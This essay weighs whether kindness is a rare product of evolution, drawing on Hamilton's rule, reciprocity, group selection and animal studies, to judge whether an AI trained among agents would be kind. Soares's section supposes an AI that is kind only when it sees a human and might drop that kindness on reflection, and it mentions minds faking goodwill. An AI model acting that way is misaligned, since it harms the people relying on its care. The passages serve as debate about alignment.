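Kin selection, reciprocity and group selection are the three standard explanations of cooperation, according to *Evolution of Cooperation*. In kin selection, a gene that makes its carriers help their relatives can spread even if helping is costly, since many of those relatives carry the gene too. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, first cousins 1/8 and strangers about 0. If the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains five, rb is 2.5 for a sibling, 0.625 for a cousin and about 0 for a stranger. Selection favours helping only the sibling, because only then is rb greater than c.

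Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested Hamilton's rule on a small bird that often loses its nest to predators. Some birds that lose a nest late in the season help to feed another pair's chicks. Each helper adds about 0.292 sons who survive to join the breeding population. Helpers' average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so this is a gain of 0.0467 for the helper's genes. Easing the father's work adds 0.0012, for a total of 0.0479. Helping also lowers the helper's own chance of surviving to the next season by about 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.0287. The gain exceeds the loss by about two thirds. The loss is the least certain figure, because the birds that did not help seemed to be in worse condition, and the researchers had to estimate how many helpers would have survived if they had not helped.

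On these figures, helping brings a net benefit only if the helper's relatedness to the brood is above about 0.1. Yet a substantial proportion of helpers feed unrelated chicks and gain nothing from it. The birds recognise kin by calls they learned when young, and their rules for choosing whom to help bring a net benefit on average, so selection has not eliminated the mistakes.

Humans use rough cues too. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) asked 196 people about their childhood relationships with full, half and stepsiblings. Among siblings who had grown up apart, people reported better relationships with closer relatives. Among those who had lived together, relatedness was not linked to the overall quality of the relationship, although full siblings reported more conflict than half-siblings. The survey relied on memory and included very few stepsiblings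 who had shared a home, so it is weak evidence about how people feel towards unrelated housemates.

### A species that tracks relatedness exactly

*Human Values Are Contingent* describes hypothetical aliens whose brains were good at mathematics before they began to live in larger groups. Evolution might have given them an instinctive sense that one individual shared 50 percent of their ancestry and another only 12.5 percent. They might then form alliances based only on shared genes or explicit agreements, and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone.

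Hamilton's rule explains how this could happen. Suppose that half of a creature's childhood companions are full siblings and the other half are unrelated, and that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. If the creature can't tell them apart, it must help everyone or no one. Average relatedness is 0.25, so helping everyone gains 1.25 for a loss of 1, and selection favours general goodwill. A creature that can tell them apart helps only its siblings, and its average net gain across all companions is 0.75, compared with 0.25 for helping everyone. Where brains can track relatedness using few resources, selection will therefore tend to replace general goodwill with help for relatives only.

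Yudkowsky and Soares mention social insects as another route to the same result. A worker ant is often her queen's daughter, while two random citizens of a large city are hardly related. A species that could populate a city with one family would have less need for feelings that bind strangers together.

Christiano doubts that confusion about kinship explains much. Humans can easily tell relatives from non-relatives, and powerful creatures from weak ones, yet they care a little about all of them. If rough cues are part of the explanation, they must have shaped a feeling that persists when people know a creature isn't related to them.

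### Reciprocity and reputation

Unrelated individuals can gain by trading favours. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the usual model, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn €3 each if both cooperate and €1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other player nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament with repeated rounds, the winner was tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two players who use it earn €30 each, while a player who always defects against it earns €14.

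Reputation also allows cooperation among people who may never meet again, because those who help others earn a good name and then receive help. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) set out to improve on earlier work, which suggests that such cooperation can collapse when people disagree about who has behaved well.

People are also generous when they can expect nothing back. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign town you will never visit again. In the dictator game, an experiment with real money, one person decides how much of a sum to share with an anonymous stranger they will never meet, and many give some of it away.

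Such generosity may come from habits suited to a world where people can't be sure they won't meet again. In the game above, suppose the partner plays tit for tat, and the two meet for ten rounds with probability p and for one round otherwise. Playing tit for tat scores 30p + 3(1 − p) on average, and always defecting scores 14p + 5(1 − p), so cooperation does better whenever p is above 1/9. A creature that was generous to everyone would therefore do well even if it never met most of them again. But the chance that a cow will return a favour is practically zero, so this can explain kindness to animals only as a habit that spread beyond the cases where it was useful.

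It also matters why good behaviour comes with real concern, when pretence might work as well. While setting out a view he rejects, Soares mentions the possible reason that people are good at spotting partners who don't really care about them, and that sociopaths have not taken over the population. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky describes an arms race between deceivers and detectors of deception that settled with neither side quite winning. That balance may have been important, because selfish people would have behaved well anyway if everyone's conduct had always been visible, and caring people would have been easy to exploit if nobody could ever detect a cheat.

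### Competition between groups

Darwin thought that communities with the largest number of sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. The historian Piers Hale explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that Darwin was answering Alfred Russel Wallace, who had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for human morality.

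Kindness can spread this way even though kind individuals leave fewer offspring than their neighbours. Suppose there are two groups of 100. Everyone leaves one offspring, plus a bonus equal to the share of helpers in their group, but each helper leaves 0.1 fewer offspring as a result of helping.

| | Helpers before | Others before | Helpers after | Others after | Change in helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
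| Group A | 80 | 20 | 136 | 36 | 80% to 79% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 22 | 96 | 20% to 19% |
| Both groups | 100 | 100 | 158 | 132 | 50% to 54% |

Helpers become a smaller share of both groups but a larger share of the whole population, because the group with more helpers grows faster. The gain lasts only if something keeps the groups different, such as migration or splitting that puts helpers together again.

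Hamilton's rule also covers this case. As *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains, r in the most general version of the rule does not have to come from family ties. Here the average helper lives in a group with 68 percent helpers and the average non-helper in one with 32 percent. The difference, 0.36, serves as r. Since b is 1 and c is 0.1, rb is 0.36, which exceeds c.

Some theorists use group selection to explain costly generosity in one-off anonymous experiments. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* mentions some versions based on events that threatened whole groups with extinction and others that rely on culture. But in all these models, the benefit goes to members of the helper's own group, so the models explain loyalty better than kindness to powerless outsiders.

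### Empathy as a shortcut

People who see someone drop a rock on their toe often wince. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that this began as a way to predict other people. Ancestral humans needed to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each human had a similar brain of their own, and could use it to pretend to be the other person and see what thoughts came up. The pretence is not fully separate from the pretender's own feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little.

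Yudkowsky adds in his conversation with Alexander that feeling some of what others feel was an easy way to become good at doing favours, because it lets a creature tell what others would like. It required only a few simple circuits on top of existing machinery. In an earlier essay on the website Read the Sequences, he argued that a mind that understood intelligence in general could instead build a separate model of another mind, with no risk of coming to share its feelings.

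Yudkowsky and Soares offer their story as a guess and expect the real history to be more complicated. Darwin had already objected to a similar theory from Adam Smith, who argued that seeing someone in pain revives memories of our own pain, which we then want to relieve. Darwin replied that we feel far more sympathy for someone we love than for someone we are indifferent to, although seeing either of them suffer should revive the same memories. Something else must affect how much sympathy we feel, and in another species it might eliminate sympathy for outsiders.

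The shortcut itself does not look unusual for an evolved mind. Members of a social species have similar brains, so any social species whose members need to predict one another could use it. It is much less clear that an AI could, because an AI does not start with a humanlike brain.

### Limited intelligence while selection acted

A very clever ancestor could have worked out when honesty was useful and when stealing was safe. Alexander asked Yudkowsky whether animals such as bats might have been too stupid to handle an "unless I get caught" exception, so they simply evolved to be honest, and humans inherited something similar. Yudkowsky thought this was part of a wider pattern, in which a mutation can more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it want descendants and understand how rotten food affects their number. He allowed that humans may have an imperfect version of the exception,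 since children test what they can get away with.

The genome also had little room for elaborate instructions. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, or about 750 megabytes in total. Yudkowsky guesses that 90 percent is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes of instructions for a brain with 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to reuse existing parts and rely on simple feelings.

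Alexander suggested that honesty might not require a special instinct. Five-year-olds who steal biscuits get caught even when they think it is safe, because they are bad at judging the risk. They might therefore learn "never steal" and never revise that rule. If so, any mind that learns its habits while it is still easy to catch could end up honest, and the human case would be less unusual.

Yudkowsky replied that the Soviet Union had tried to raise a new kind of human being and failed, because upbringing can only bring out what is already in people. He compared upbringing to cold weather, which triggers thicker fur only in species with the machinery to grow it. He also mentioned that people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, which psychologists usually explain by a built-in ability to detect cheating. This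 is good evidence that humans aren't blank slates, but it isn't evidence that a child needs a special instinct to learn a blanket rule against stealing, so Alexander's explanation remains possible.

### Culture

Genes alone did not produce the belief that all people matter equally. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they are equal in the eyes of Heaven, played a large part in ending most slavery. This belief may also have helped Christianity spread, because Christians who cared about the souls of distant strangers sent missionaries to convert them. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that humanity would have reached universalism by some other route, but they think history suggests universalism was more fragile than that. They add that nobody has seen whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two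 without such a religion.

Universal concern evidently did not depend on a single religion. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone more than four centuries before Christianity began. Jains and Buddhists in India extended concern to animals, and the emperor Ashoka issued edicts in the third century BC restricting the killing of many species. Christianity also did not reliably produce universal concern, since many Christians owned slaves and used scripture to defend slavery. But all these traditions arose among humans. They are evidence that human culture could have reached similar ideals by different paths, but not that a species with different feelings would have found those ideals attractive.

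### Soares's case that niceness is unnatural

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues against the hope that training an AI among other agents would make it kind in roughly the way that living among other people made humans kind. He defends four propositions:

1. A mind could do the work that kindness did for human ancestors without being kind.
2. Human kindness is full of details that came from ancestral surroundings and from how human brains work, and different details would probably produce something that isn't kind in the relevant sense.
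3. Empathy and other important parts of kindness seem to depend on quirks in the design of human minds.
4. Kindness is likely to disappear when a mind reflects on its own goals and tries to remove the conflicts among them.

Soares lists ways to win allies without kindness, such as building a long record of honesty, having a mind that others can read, or merging immediately with potential allies. A mind that adopts some of its allies' goals must still decide how much weight to give them, how long to stay patient, what counts as cheating, and how to guard against people who fake goodwill. Power corrupts humans, and he suggests a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind in a way nobody would know to watch for.

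To illustrate the danger of reflection, Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when it can see a smiling human in front of its camera. On noticing the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might discard the kindness altogether. Reflection can also magnify a small amount of kindness. In his human example, someone enjoys being snide about rival groups but has a small doubt about it, and on reflection sides with the doubt and becomes kinder. Soares says that each of his specific stories is implausible, and that his point is how much the outcome depends on small differences.

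*Human Values Are Contingent* applies the same reasoning to aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares think human affections blurred into general goodwill because of shortcuts that evolution took at a particular stage of brain development. Concern for every sentient being goes at least slightly against the direct pull of natural selection, and humans reached it through a long series of biological and cultural turns. They would therefore not be shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders, though they don't present that figure as their best estimate. They recommend that anyone who believes evolution tends towards kindness put the theory to a middle-aged evolutionary biologist known for quiet competence.

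The propositions give good reason not to assume that kindness is inevitable, but they are much weaker evidence that it is rare. Every complicated trait, even one that appears repeatedly, depends on many details. Eyes have evolved many times in very different forms, but listing the peculiarities of the human eye would not show how common eyes are.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano makes this complaint about a similar list of Yudkowsky's. He counts about ten items, including the need to trade favours, the inability to track debts and kinship explicitly, the use of empathy to model others, and the influence of religion. He accepts that such things affected how kind humans became, but he can't find any argument that the human settings favoured kindness more than the settings that other species are likely to have.

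Nobody chose humans because their history was favourable to kindness. He infers that if ten things in that history happened to encourage kindness, other species' histories will also contain things that encourage it. He also thinks the list makes it harder to claim that kindness is "super weird", since five independent ways to produce something give little reason to expect that it almost never happens.

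Lists of the causes of human kindness are biased, because the people who make them look for features of human evolution that promoted kindness and pass over those that worked against it. For example, humans descend from hunters who lived by killing other animals, and probably from people who sometimes fought their neighbours to the death. A fair comparison would include such features, and it might show that humans had a fairly ordinary mixture of influences for and against kindness.

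Christiano's main argument is statistical. Humans could easily be an extreme case if a single condition determined how kind a species is. But if kindness is the sum of many separate influences, most species will have a mix of favourable and unfavourable ones, and extreme totals will be rare.

### Causes that add and causes that must all be present

Suppose each species has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of ten independent conditions. Then 89 percent of species will meet between three and seven of them. Whether those species are kind depends on how many of the conditions kindness requires.

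| Conditions needed for kindness | Share of species that are kind if each condition has a 50% chance | Share if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 89% |
| At least 3 | 95% | 32% |
| At least 5 | 62% | 3.3% |
| At least 7 | 17% | 0.09% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |

Christiano's view belongs near the top of the table, especially since the kindness he has in mind is slight, and Yudkowsky and Soares's belongs near the bottom. The table also shows that adding isn't enough to make kindness common. If each condition is rare and a species needs five of them, only about one in thirty species will be kind, which is close to the 5 percent that Christiano attributes to Yudkowsky.

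The conditions may also strengthen one another. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* presents a model in which members of a group reward each other for being generous to relatives they share. High levels of altruism can then evolve even when relatedness is low, because reputation adds to the effect of kinship.

Suppose each of ten conditions multiplies a species' kindness by 1.5 or by 0.5, with equal chances. The luckiest species will be about 58 times as kind as the average, and the unluckiest about a thousandth as kind. Only 17 percent of species will be above the average, because a few very kind ones raise the average. Humans could well be one of those few. But if the average species gave 1 percent of its resources to weaker creatures, even the unluckiest would give about ten millionths of its resources, which is above Christiano's threshold of one millionth. Multiplying the factors makes great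 kindness rare, but it eliminates slight kindness only if some of the factors can be close to zero.

Limited intelligence is the most plausible candidate for such a factor. Living among relatives and trading favours could lead a clever species to calculate carefully rather than feel affection, so these conditions may produce real concern only in creatures that can't calculate well. Suppose limited intelligence is essential and a species also needs at least three of the nine other conditions, each of which has a 50 percent chance of being met. Then 91 percent of species will be kind if all of them have limited intelligence, but only 9 percent will be if a tenth of them do.

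Nearly all intelligent species that evolved probably meet this condition. Evolution builds complicated brains from simpler ones, so the ancestors of any intelligent species were once much less intelligent, and many would already have been living in groups. Aliens could have learned mathematics before they became social, but something other than social life would have had to favor brains that use so much energy. Other evolved minds are therefore likely to share the condition that seems most necessary for kindness, though minds from other optimization processes may lack it.

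### Selection after a mind becomes clever

The argument that human kindness had unusual causes is the only one in the exchange that Christiano found compelling. Natural selection shaped human feelings while human ancestors were fairly stupid, and humans became clever only recently. He agrees that if selection had kept acting on clever humans for long enough, they would eventually have become less kind. Developers, by contrast, can keep training an AI long after it becomes clever.

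Natural selection could take tens of thousands of years to nearly eliminate human kindness. Suppose that 99 percent of people carry a gene variant for kindness, and that it reduces their number of surviving offspring by 1 percent when the people around them are good at calculating their own advantage. After 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, 93 percent of people would still carry it. The share would take more than 900 generations, or about 23,000 years, to fall to 1 percent. Writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, so kindness could have survived until now even if civilization had selected against it the whole time.

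Christiano concedes that more optimization removes kindness, but only if being kind is a disadvantage by the criterion in use. In the example, a variant that carried no disadvantage would still be at about 99 percent after 900 generations, apart from chance. He accepts that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. But if kindness to humans doesn't lower the AI's score, long training alone is no reason to expect the kindness to disappear.

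## Testing whether other social animals add new cases

Natural selection has produced many other social species, which could provide cases besides humans. Asking whether any of them is omnicidal doesn't help. Chimpanzees have never tried to exterminate humanity, but this isn't evidence of goodwill because they couldn't plan such a thing.

Biologists can measure how often animals kill members of their own species, whether they kill the infants of rivals, how they treat strangers, and whether they help others without being asked. How they treat infants and outnumbered strangers comes closest to a test of kindness in the narrow sense.

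### Killing across the mammals

In the widest survey of killing, *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (2016), Gómez, Verdú and colleagues collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. They worked out what share of each species' deaths were caused by its own members, through infanticide, cannibalism, fights over mates, attacks between groups and so on. Almost 40 percent of the species had such killings on record. The average share was 0.3 percent of deaths, adjusted for how closely the species are related. It was higher in social species than in solitary ones, and in territorial species than in others. Group living evidently doesn't make a species gentle, although solitary animals also have fewer chances to kill each other.

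Meerkats kill more than 19 percent of their own kind, the highest rate in a study's chart reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016). Yet they also guard and feed one another's pups, and *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* cites their joint defence of territory as an example of cooperation. A dominant female often kills the pups of her subordinates, who may then nurse hers. A species' skill at cooperation is therefore poor evidence that it will be kind to the weak.

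Gómez and colleagues also used the mammal family tree to predict that 2 percent of human deaths would be caused by other humans. That is about seven times the mammal average but close to their estimates for the first primates (2.3 percent) and the ancestral ape (1.8 percent). Remains from prehistoric bands and tribes fit the prediction. Rates were higher than predicted in most later historical periods and much lower in modern states. Not every fatal injury leaves a mark on bone, and rates varied greatly within each period, so the match is only approximate. If it holds, early humans were ordinary members of a violent branch of the mammals, which supports Christiano's doubt that human history was unusually favourable to kindness.

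In *Origins of violence*, Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026) compared five types of aggression in 100 species of wild, group-living primates, including humans. Ancestry had a stronger effect on lethal aggression than on mild aggression, and they concluded that the two have largely evolved separately. A species whose members often quarrel may therefore rarely kill each other.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

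Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and they differ sharply in how often they kill. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, combined five decades of observations from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. They found one suspected killing by bonobos. The bonobo record covers 92 years of observation, compared with 426 for chimpanzees, but at the chimpanzee rate it would have contained about 33 killings.

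Only eastern chimpanzees clearly kill more often than bonobos. Western chimpanzees kill so rarely that they cannot be distinguished from bonobos in the data. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killing was rare at Taï, a western site, even when communities there were larger and more crowded.

Wilson and colleagues found that the number of adult males and the population density predicted killings by chimpanzees much better than human feeding or disturbance of their forests, the causes some researchers had suggested. The highest rate was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the animals.

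About two thirds of the killings were attacks on members of other communities, and attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that killing is a way to eliminate rivals when the attackers face little risk. These attacks are the closest animal parallel to a mind with far more power than those around it, and in them greater power made killing more likely. Attackers sometimes took an infant from a mother they seemed able to kill and left her alive, but nobody knows whether they were holding back or had no interest in her.

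*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that after the Ngogo chimpanzees killed many of their neighbours and took over territory, females had more babies and more of the infants survived. The Ngogo community later split in two, and members of one side killed infants from the other, along with adult males they had lived with for years. Dunn (2026), in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?*, interviewed John Mitani, who has studied these chimpanzees since 1995, about the killings. The known toll by April was seven adult males and 17 infants, according to Hindustan Times' *Animals in combat mode* (2026).

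Chimpanzees also attack other species in groups. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered a group of gorillas and killed an infant. The motive may have been food, competition or both.

Bonobos can be aggressive too. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* compared captive groups of both species, and bonobos made up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. Groups of the same species differed so much that a researcher who watched only one group of each could have concluded that either species was the more aggressive one. Wild bonobos differ from wild chimpanzees in that their conflicts rarely end in death.

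### The infants of rivals

An infant can't fight back, form alliances or return a favour, so infanticide is a direct test of how animals treat the powerless. Lukas and Huchard, in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, gathered field observations on 260 mammal species and found that males kill infants in 119 of them. The share depends on how the species lives:

| Way of living | Species | Share with infanticide by males |
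|---|---|---|
| Stable groups of both sexes | 112 | 66% |
| Solitary | 78 | 40% |
| Groups of females only | 31 | 23% |
| Pairs | 39 | 18% |

A male who kills another male's infant can often mate with the mother sooner, because nursing delays her next pregnancy. He gains little in species that breed once a year, since the mother would have to wait for the next season anyway. Infanticide accordingly occurs in 28 percent of those species and 76 percent of others. It is also more common where a few males father most of the young and don't stay dominant for long.

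Infanticide by males seems to have evolved many separate times. Lukas and Huchard found that it tends to disappear in lineages where females mate with many males, so that no male can be sure an infant isn't his own. These males stopped killing because it no longer helped them reproduce, so the change doesn't show that they became kinder.

*A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* reports that Lukas and Huchard found infanticide by females in 89 of 289 species, and that close kinship within a group doesn't always protect the young. The review *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* mentions infanticide in insects, birds and fish, and a case in which a killer whale helped her adult son kill an unrelated infant.

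One confirmed case is enough to put a species on such a list, and humans would be on it too. The counts are therefore evidence that selection seldom rules out killing infants, but not that the typical animal kills them. They are also consistent with either complete indifference or the slight kindness Christiano has in mind, which wouldn't stop a male from killing a strange infant for the chance to have his own offspring. Detecting slight kindness requires checking whether animals help others when they give up almost nothing by doing so.

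### Helping without a request

Burkart, Allon and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children. Any member of a group could operate a device that delivered food to the others but gave the operator nothing. Lion tamarins, small monkeys from Brazil, did this in nearly every trial, while several other species hardly ever did.

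Burkart and colleagues then checked which features of a species predicted its score. The best predictor was how much care infants receive from individuals other than their mothers. Once they took this into account, strong bonds between adults, tolerance around food and hunting together explained little. Among the nonhuman species, those with larger brains helped slightly less. The children's score was within one standard deviation of the score predicted from the pattern in other primates.

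This is some of the best evidence that part of human kindness has an ordinary cause. If shared care of infants makes primates helpful, and human ancestors adopted it, human helpfulness needs no special explanation. But the other great apes don't raise their young this way, so the cause may be uncommon. The recipients were also group-mates, so the results don't show how the same animals would treat a stranger.

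The sample of 15 species provides less evidence than its size suggests. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* notes that 11 of the species contributed only one group each. The three monkey species in the sample that share infant care most extensively, a marmoset and two tamarins, all belong to the same small family.

Test results don't always match behaviour in the wild. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that adult bonobos failed to help both in this test and in a simpler one, where they chose between rewarding only themselves and rewarding a partner too. Wild bonobos, however, give food even to members of other groups.

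### Help across group boundaries

Samuni and Surbeck (2023), in *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos*, studied grooming, alliances and food sharing between neighbouring groups. The work took two years in the forests of the Democratic Republic of Congo (Harvard Gazette, *Insight into evolution of cooperation*, 2023). Six percent of shared food and 16 percent of alliances crossed a group boundary, and only about one in seven of the animals that gave food to the other group got any back (Science News Explores, *Bonobos cooperate across social groups*).

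These figures show behaviour closer to kindness towards outsiders than anything chimpanzees do, but not quite the same. In the alliances, bonobos joined forces to attack a third. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group chose similarly cooperative partners in the other group, so the recipients were potential allies rather than helpless strangers. The adoption of two infants from outside the group by females at Wamba, another Congolese site, reported in 2021, is a better example. An orphan from another group has nothing to offer the female who adopts it, although she may simply be responding to infants in general.

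*What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins* (Samuni, Connor and colleagues, 2026) compares bonobos with Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins. Members of both species bear costs to cooperate with unrelated individuals from other groups. The ancestors of dolphins and primates diverged roughly 90 million years ago, and the two lineages have lived very differently since.

### Why ten species may be only two or three cases

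Related species are not independent cases, because they can share a trait inherited from a common ancestor. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985 that tests which treat them as independent exaggerate the evidence. He proposed comparing close relatives with each other instead. Any difference between two sister species arose after they separated, so it is independent of a difference between another pair elsewhere in the evolutionary tree.

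Ignoring ancestry can create false patterns. In Lukas and Huchard's data, species with and without infanticide seemed to differ in lifespan and litter size, but neither difference was statistically significant after they controlled for ancestry.

In a hypothetical evolutionary tree, only ten species help strangers. Six belong to family A, three to family B, and the last is a distant relative called C. Species X, which doesn't help strangers, is more closely related to family A than family B is.

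The six species in A presumably inherited the habit of helping strangers from one ancestor, and the three in B from another. With C, that makes three independent origins. But the common ancestor of A, B and X may have had the habit, in which case X lost it and there were only two origins. Each history requires three changes, either three gains or two gains and a loss, so we can't tell from the tree alone which is right.

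The count must include failures too. Suppose all ten helpful species share infant care and X does not. Another species, on its own branch, shares infant care but does not help strangers. Someone who treats species as independent counts ten successes in eleven and, starting from a flat prior, estimates an 85 percent chance that the next species with shared care will help. Counting separate lineages instead gives three successes in four, or two in three, which lowers the estimate to 67 or 60 percent respectively.

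Related species are partly independent of each other. Gómez and colleagues measured their resemblance with λ, which is 0 if related species are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 if they are as alike as we would expect if the trait had changed gradually and at random along the evolutionary tree. For lethal violence, λ was above 0.60 but below 1. Suppose that six species shared the first 90 percent of their history. If λ is 1, their correlation is 0.9 and their effective sample size is 1.1 independent species. If λ is 0.6, the correlation is 0.54 and the effective sample size is 1.6.

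Humans and their nearest relatives pose the same puzzle as families A and B. Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, and the human line separated from theirs earlier. Humans and bonobos sometimes cooperate with outsiders, whereas chimpanzees usually avoid or attack them. Either this cooperation arose twice, or the common ancestor of all three had it and chimpanzees lost it. *Good neighbors* (2023) quotes a commentary in which the anthropologist Joan Silk warns against reconstructing human ancestors from bonobos alone. Chimpanzees are more like humans than bonobos are in other ways. They hunt more often, use tools, and form strong bonds between males who support each other in fights.

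Even a few independent cases could help settle the disagreement between two people who both gave kindness a 5 percent chance but differed in how sure they were of that rate. After seeing only humans, their estimates were 9.5 and 52.5 percent. If biologists examined ten separate social lineages and found kindness to outsiders in three of them (humans, bonobos and dolphins), the estimates would be 13 and 28 percent. The seven lineages without the trait would do as much to bring the estimates together as the three with it. If humans and bonobos inherited the trait together, that would be two cases out of nine, and the estimates would be 10 and 21 percent. Nobody has done such a count, and cooperation between groups is at best a rough stand-in for kindness.

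### Convergent evolution

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Shulman and Bostrom use it to avoid the observation selection effect, because observers are not guaranteed to find intelligence outside their own ancestry. If intelligence also evolved in other lineages, it was probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve from the lineages' last common ancestor.

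| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans |
|---|---|
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago |
| Crows and ravens | about 300 million years ago |
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago |

The ancestor humans share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and tool use.

The same reasoning applies to kindness. Even if only kind species ever ask about kindness, they could easily have found themselves on a planet where no other animal helps outsiders. The bias that affects the human case under SSA therefore doesn't affect the evidence from bonobos and dolphins. The evidence also suggests that helping arose more than once in both parrots and primates. *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* notes that ancestry doesn't explain which species help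 in experiments, and that ways of living may have produced the behaviour independently.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that when several lineages evolve the same trait, they can all be relying on the same earlier luck. Eyes have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. If those proteins and genes arose by a rare accident, eyes could be common on Earth and almost absent elsewhere. Conditions on Earth may also have been unusually favourable.

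Kindness could also depend on a shared ingredient. Hormones related to oxytocin, which affects bonding in mammals, occur in birds, octopuses and even worms, so they are probably older than the wormlike ancestor. If sociable feelings depend on these hormones, every social animal on Earth has inherited the same lucky ingredient. But the role of oxytocin can change. It can make humans friendlier to outsiders, yet *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found no rise in oxytocin activity when other groups were present. Similar behaviour may therefore have different causes even in close relatives.

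Shulman offers three interpretations of animal intelligence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be one very hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or their common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to build on. Animal kindness can be interpreted in the same three ways. Concern for outsiders may come easily to social animals, the step from helping companions to caring about the powerless may be very hard, or some early animal may have had emotions that were unusually easy to extend.

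We can't run anything close to a full test, because no other living species has human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this would be unsurprising even if such intelligence evolved easily, since the first species to reach it tends to prevent others from doing so. They attribute the extinction of all other hominids to humans. If they are right, humans eliminated the species that would have been most useful for comparison. That would also be discouraging evidence about how an intelligent species treats its closest rivals.

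### Ants, elephants, whales, crows and octopuses

Ants evolved social life separately from mammals. African Matabele ants, which raid termite nests, carry injured companions home, where other ants treat their wounds. The rescuers respond to chemicals that the injured ants release, and they do not help ants from other colonies, even though their behaviour looks like compassion. Argentine ants form supercolonies in which workers from nests hundreds of kilometres apart accept each other, even though many are hardly related. Where two supercolonies meet, the workers kill each other in huge numbers. Ants are good evidence that large-scale cooperation can evolve without any concern for outsiders, at least in creatures with very small brains.

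Elephants are a more encouraging example. Females live in family groups, look after each other's calves and sometimes try to lift companions who have collapsed. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that credits elephants with empathy and compares their mental abilities to those of great apes. But their gentleness seems to depend on upbringing. In the 1990s, young males orphaned by culls elsewhere killed dozens of white rhinos in South Africa's Pilanesberg park. The killings stopped after managers brought in older males.

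Gómez and colleagues found little lethal violence among whales, although killings at sea are hard to observe. Humpback whales sometimes drive killer whales away from seals and other prey, with no obvious benefit to themselves. The humpbacks may be applying a habit that evolved to protect their own calves, much as human affection may have spread beyond family and friends.

In an experiment by Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, moved their hidden food after another bird had watched them hide it if they had stolen food from other birds before. Jays that had never stolen mostly left their food where it was. The thieves seem to have used their own experience to predict what the watcher would do. If so, the shortcut that may underlie human empathy also evolved in birds, which used it to protect their food from thieves. Azure-winged magpies, which are in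 the same family and raise their young cooperatively, do give food to companions in a version of the test that Burkart and colleagues used.

Most octopuses live alone. A mother guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so the young never know a parent. Many species also eat smaller members of their own kind. Octopuses show that considerable intelligence can evolve without social life and doesn't by itself produce kindness, but we can't tell from them what an octopus would be like if its ancestors had lived in families for millions of years.

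### Which species share the special conditions

Other animals share some of the six conditions that may have made humans a special case, though several entries in this table are rough judgements:

| | Lives among relatives | Trades favours | Groups compete | Uses own mind to predict others | Limited intelligence while selection acted | Culture that values all outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
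| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some societies |
| Chimpanzees | Yes | Yes | Yes, often lethally | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Bonobos | Yes | Yes | Mildly | Perhaps | Yes | No |
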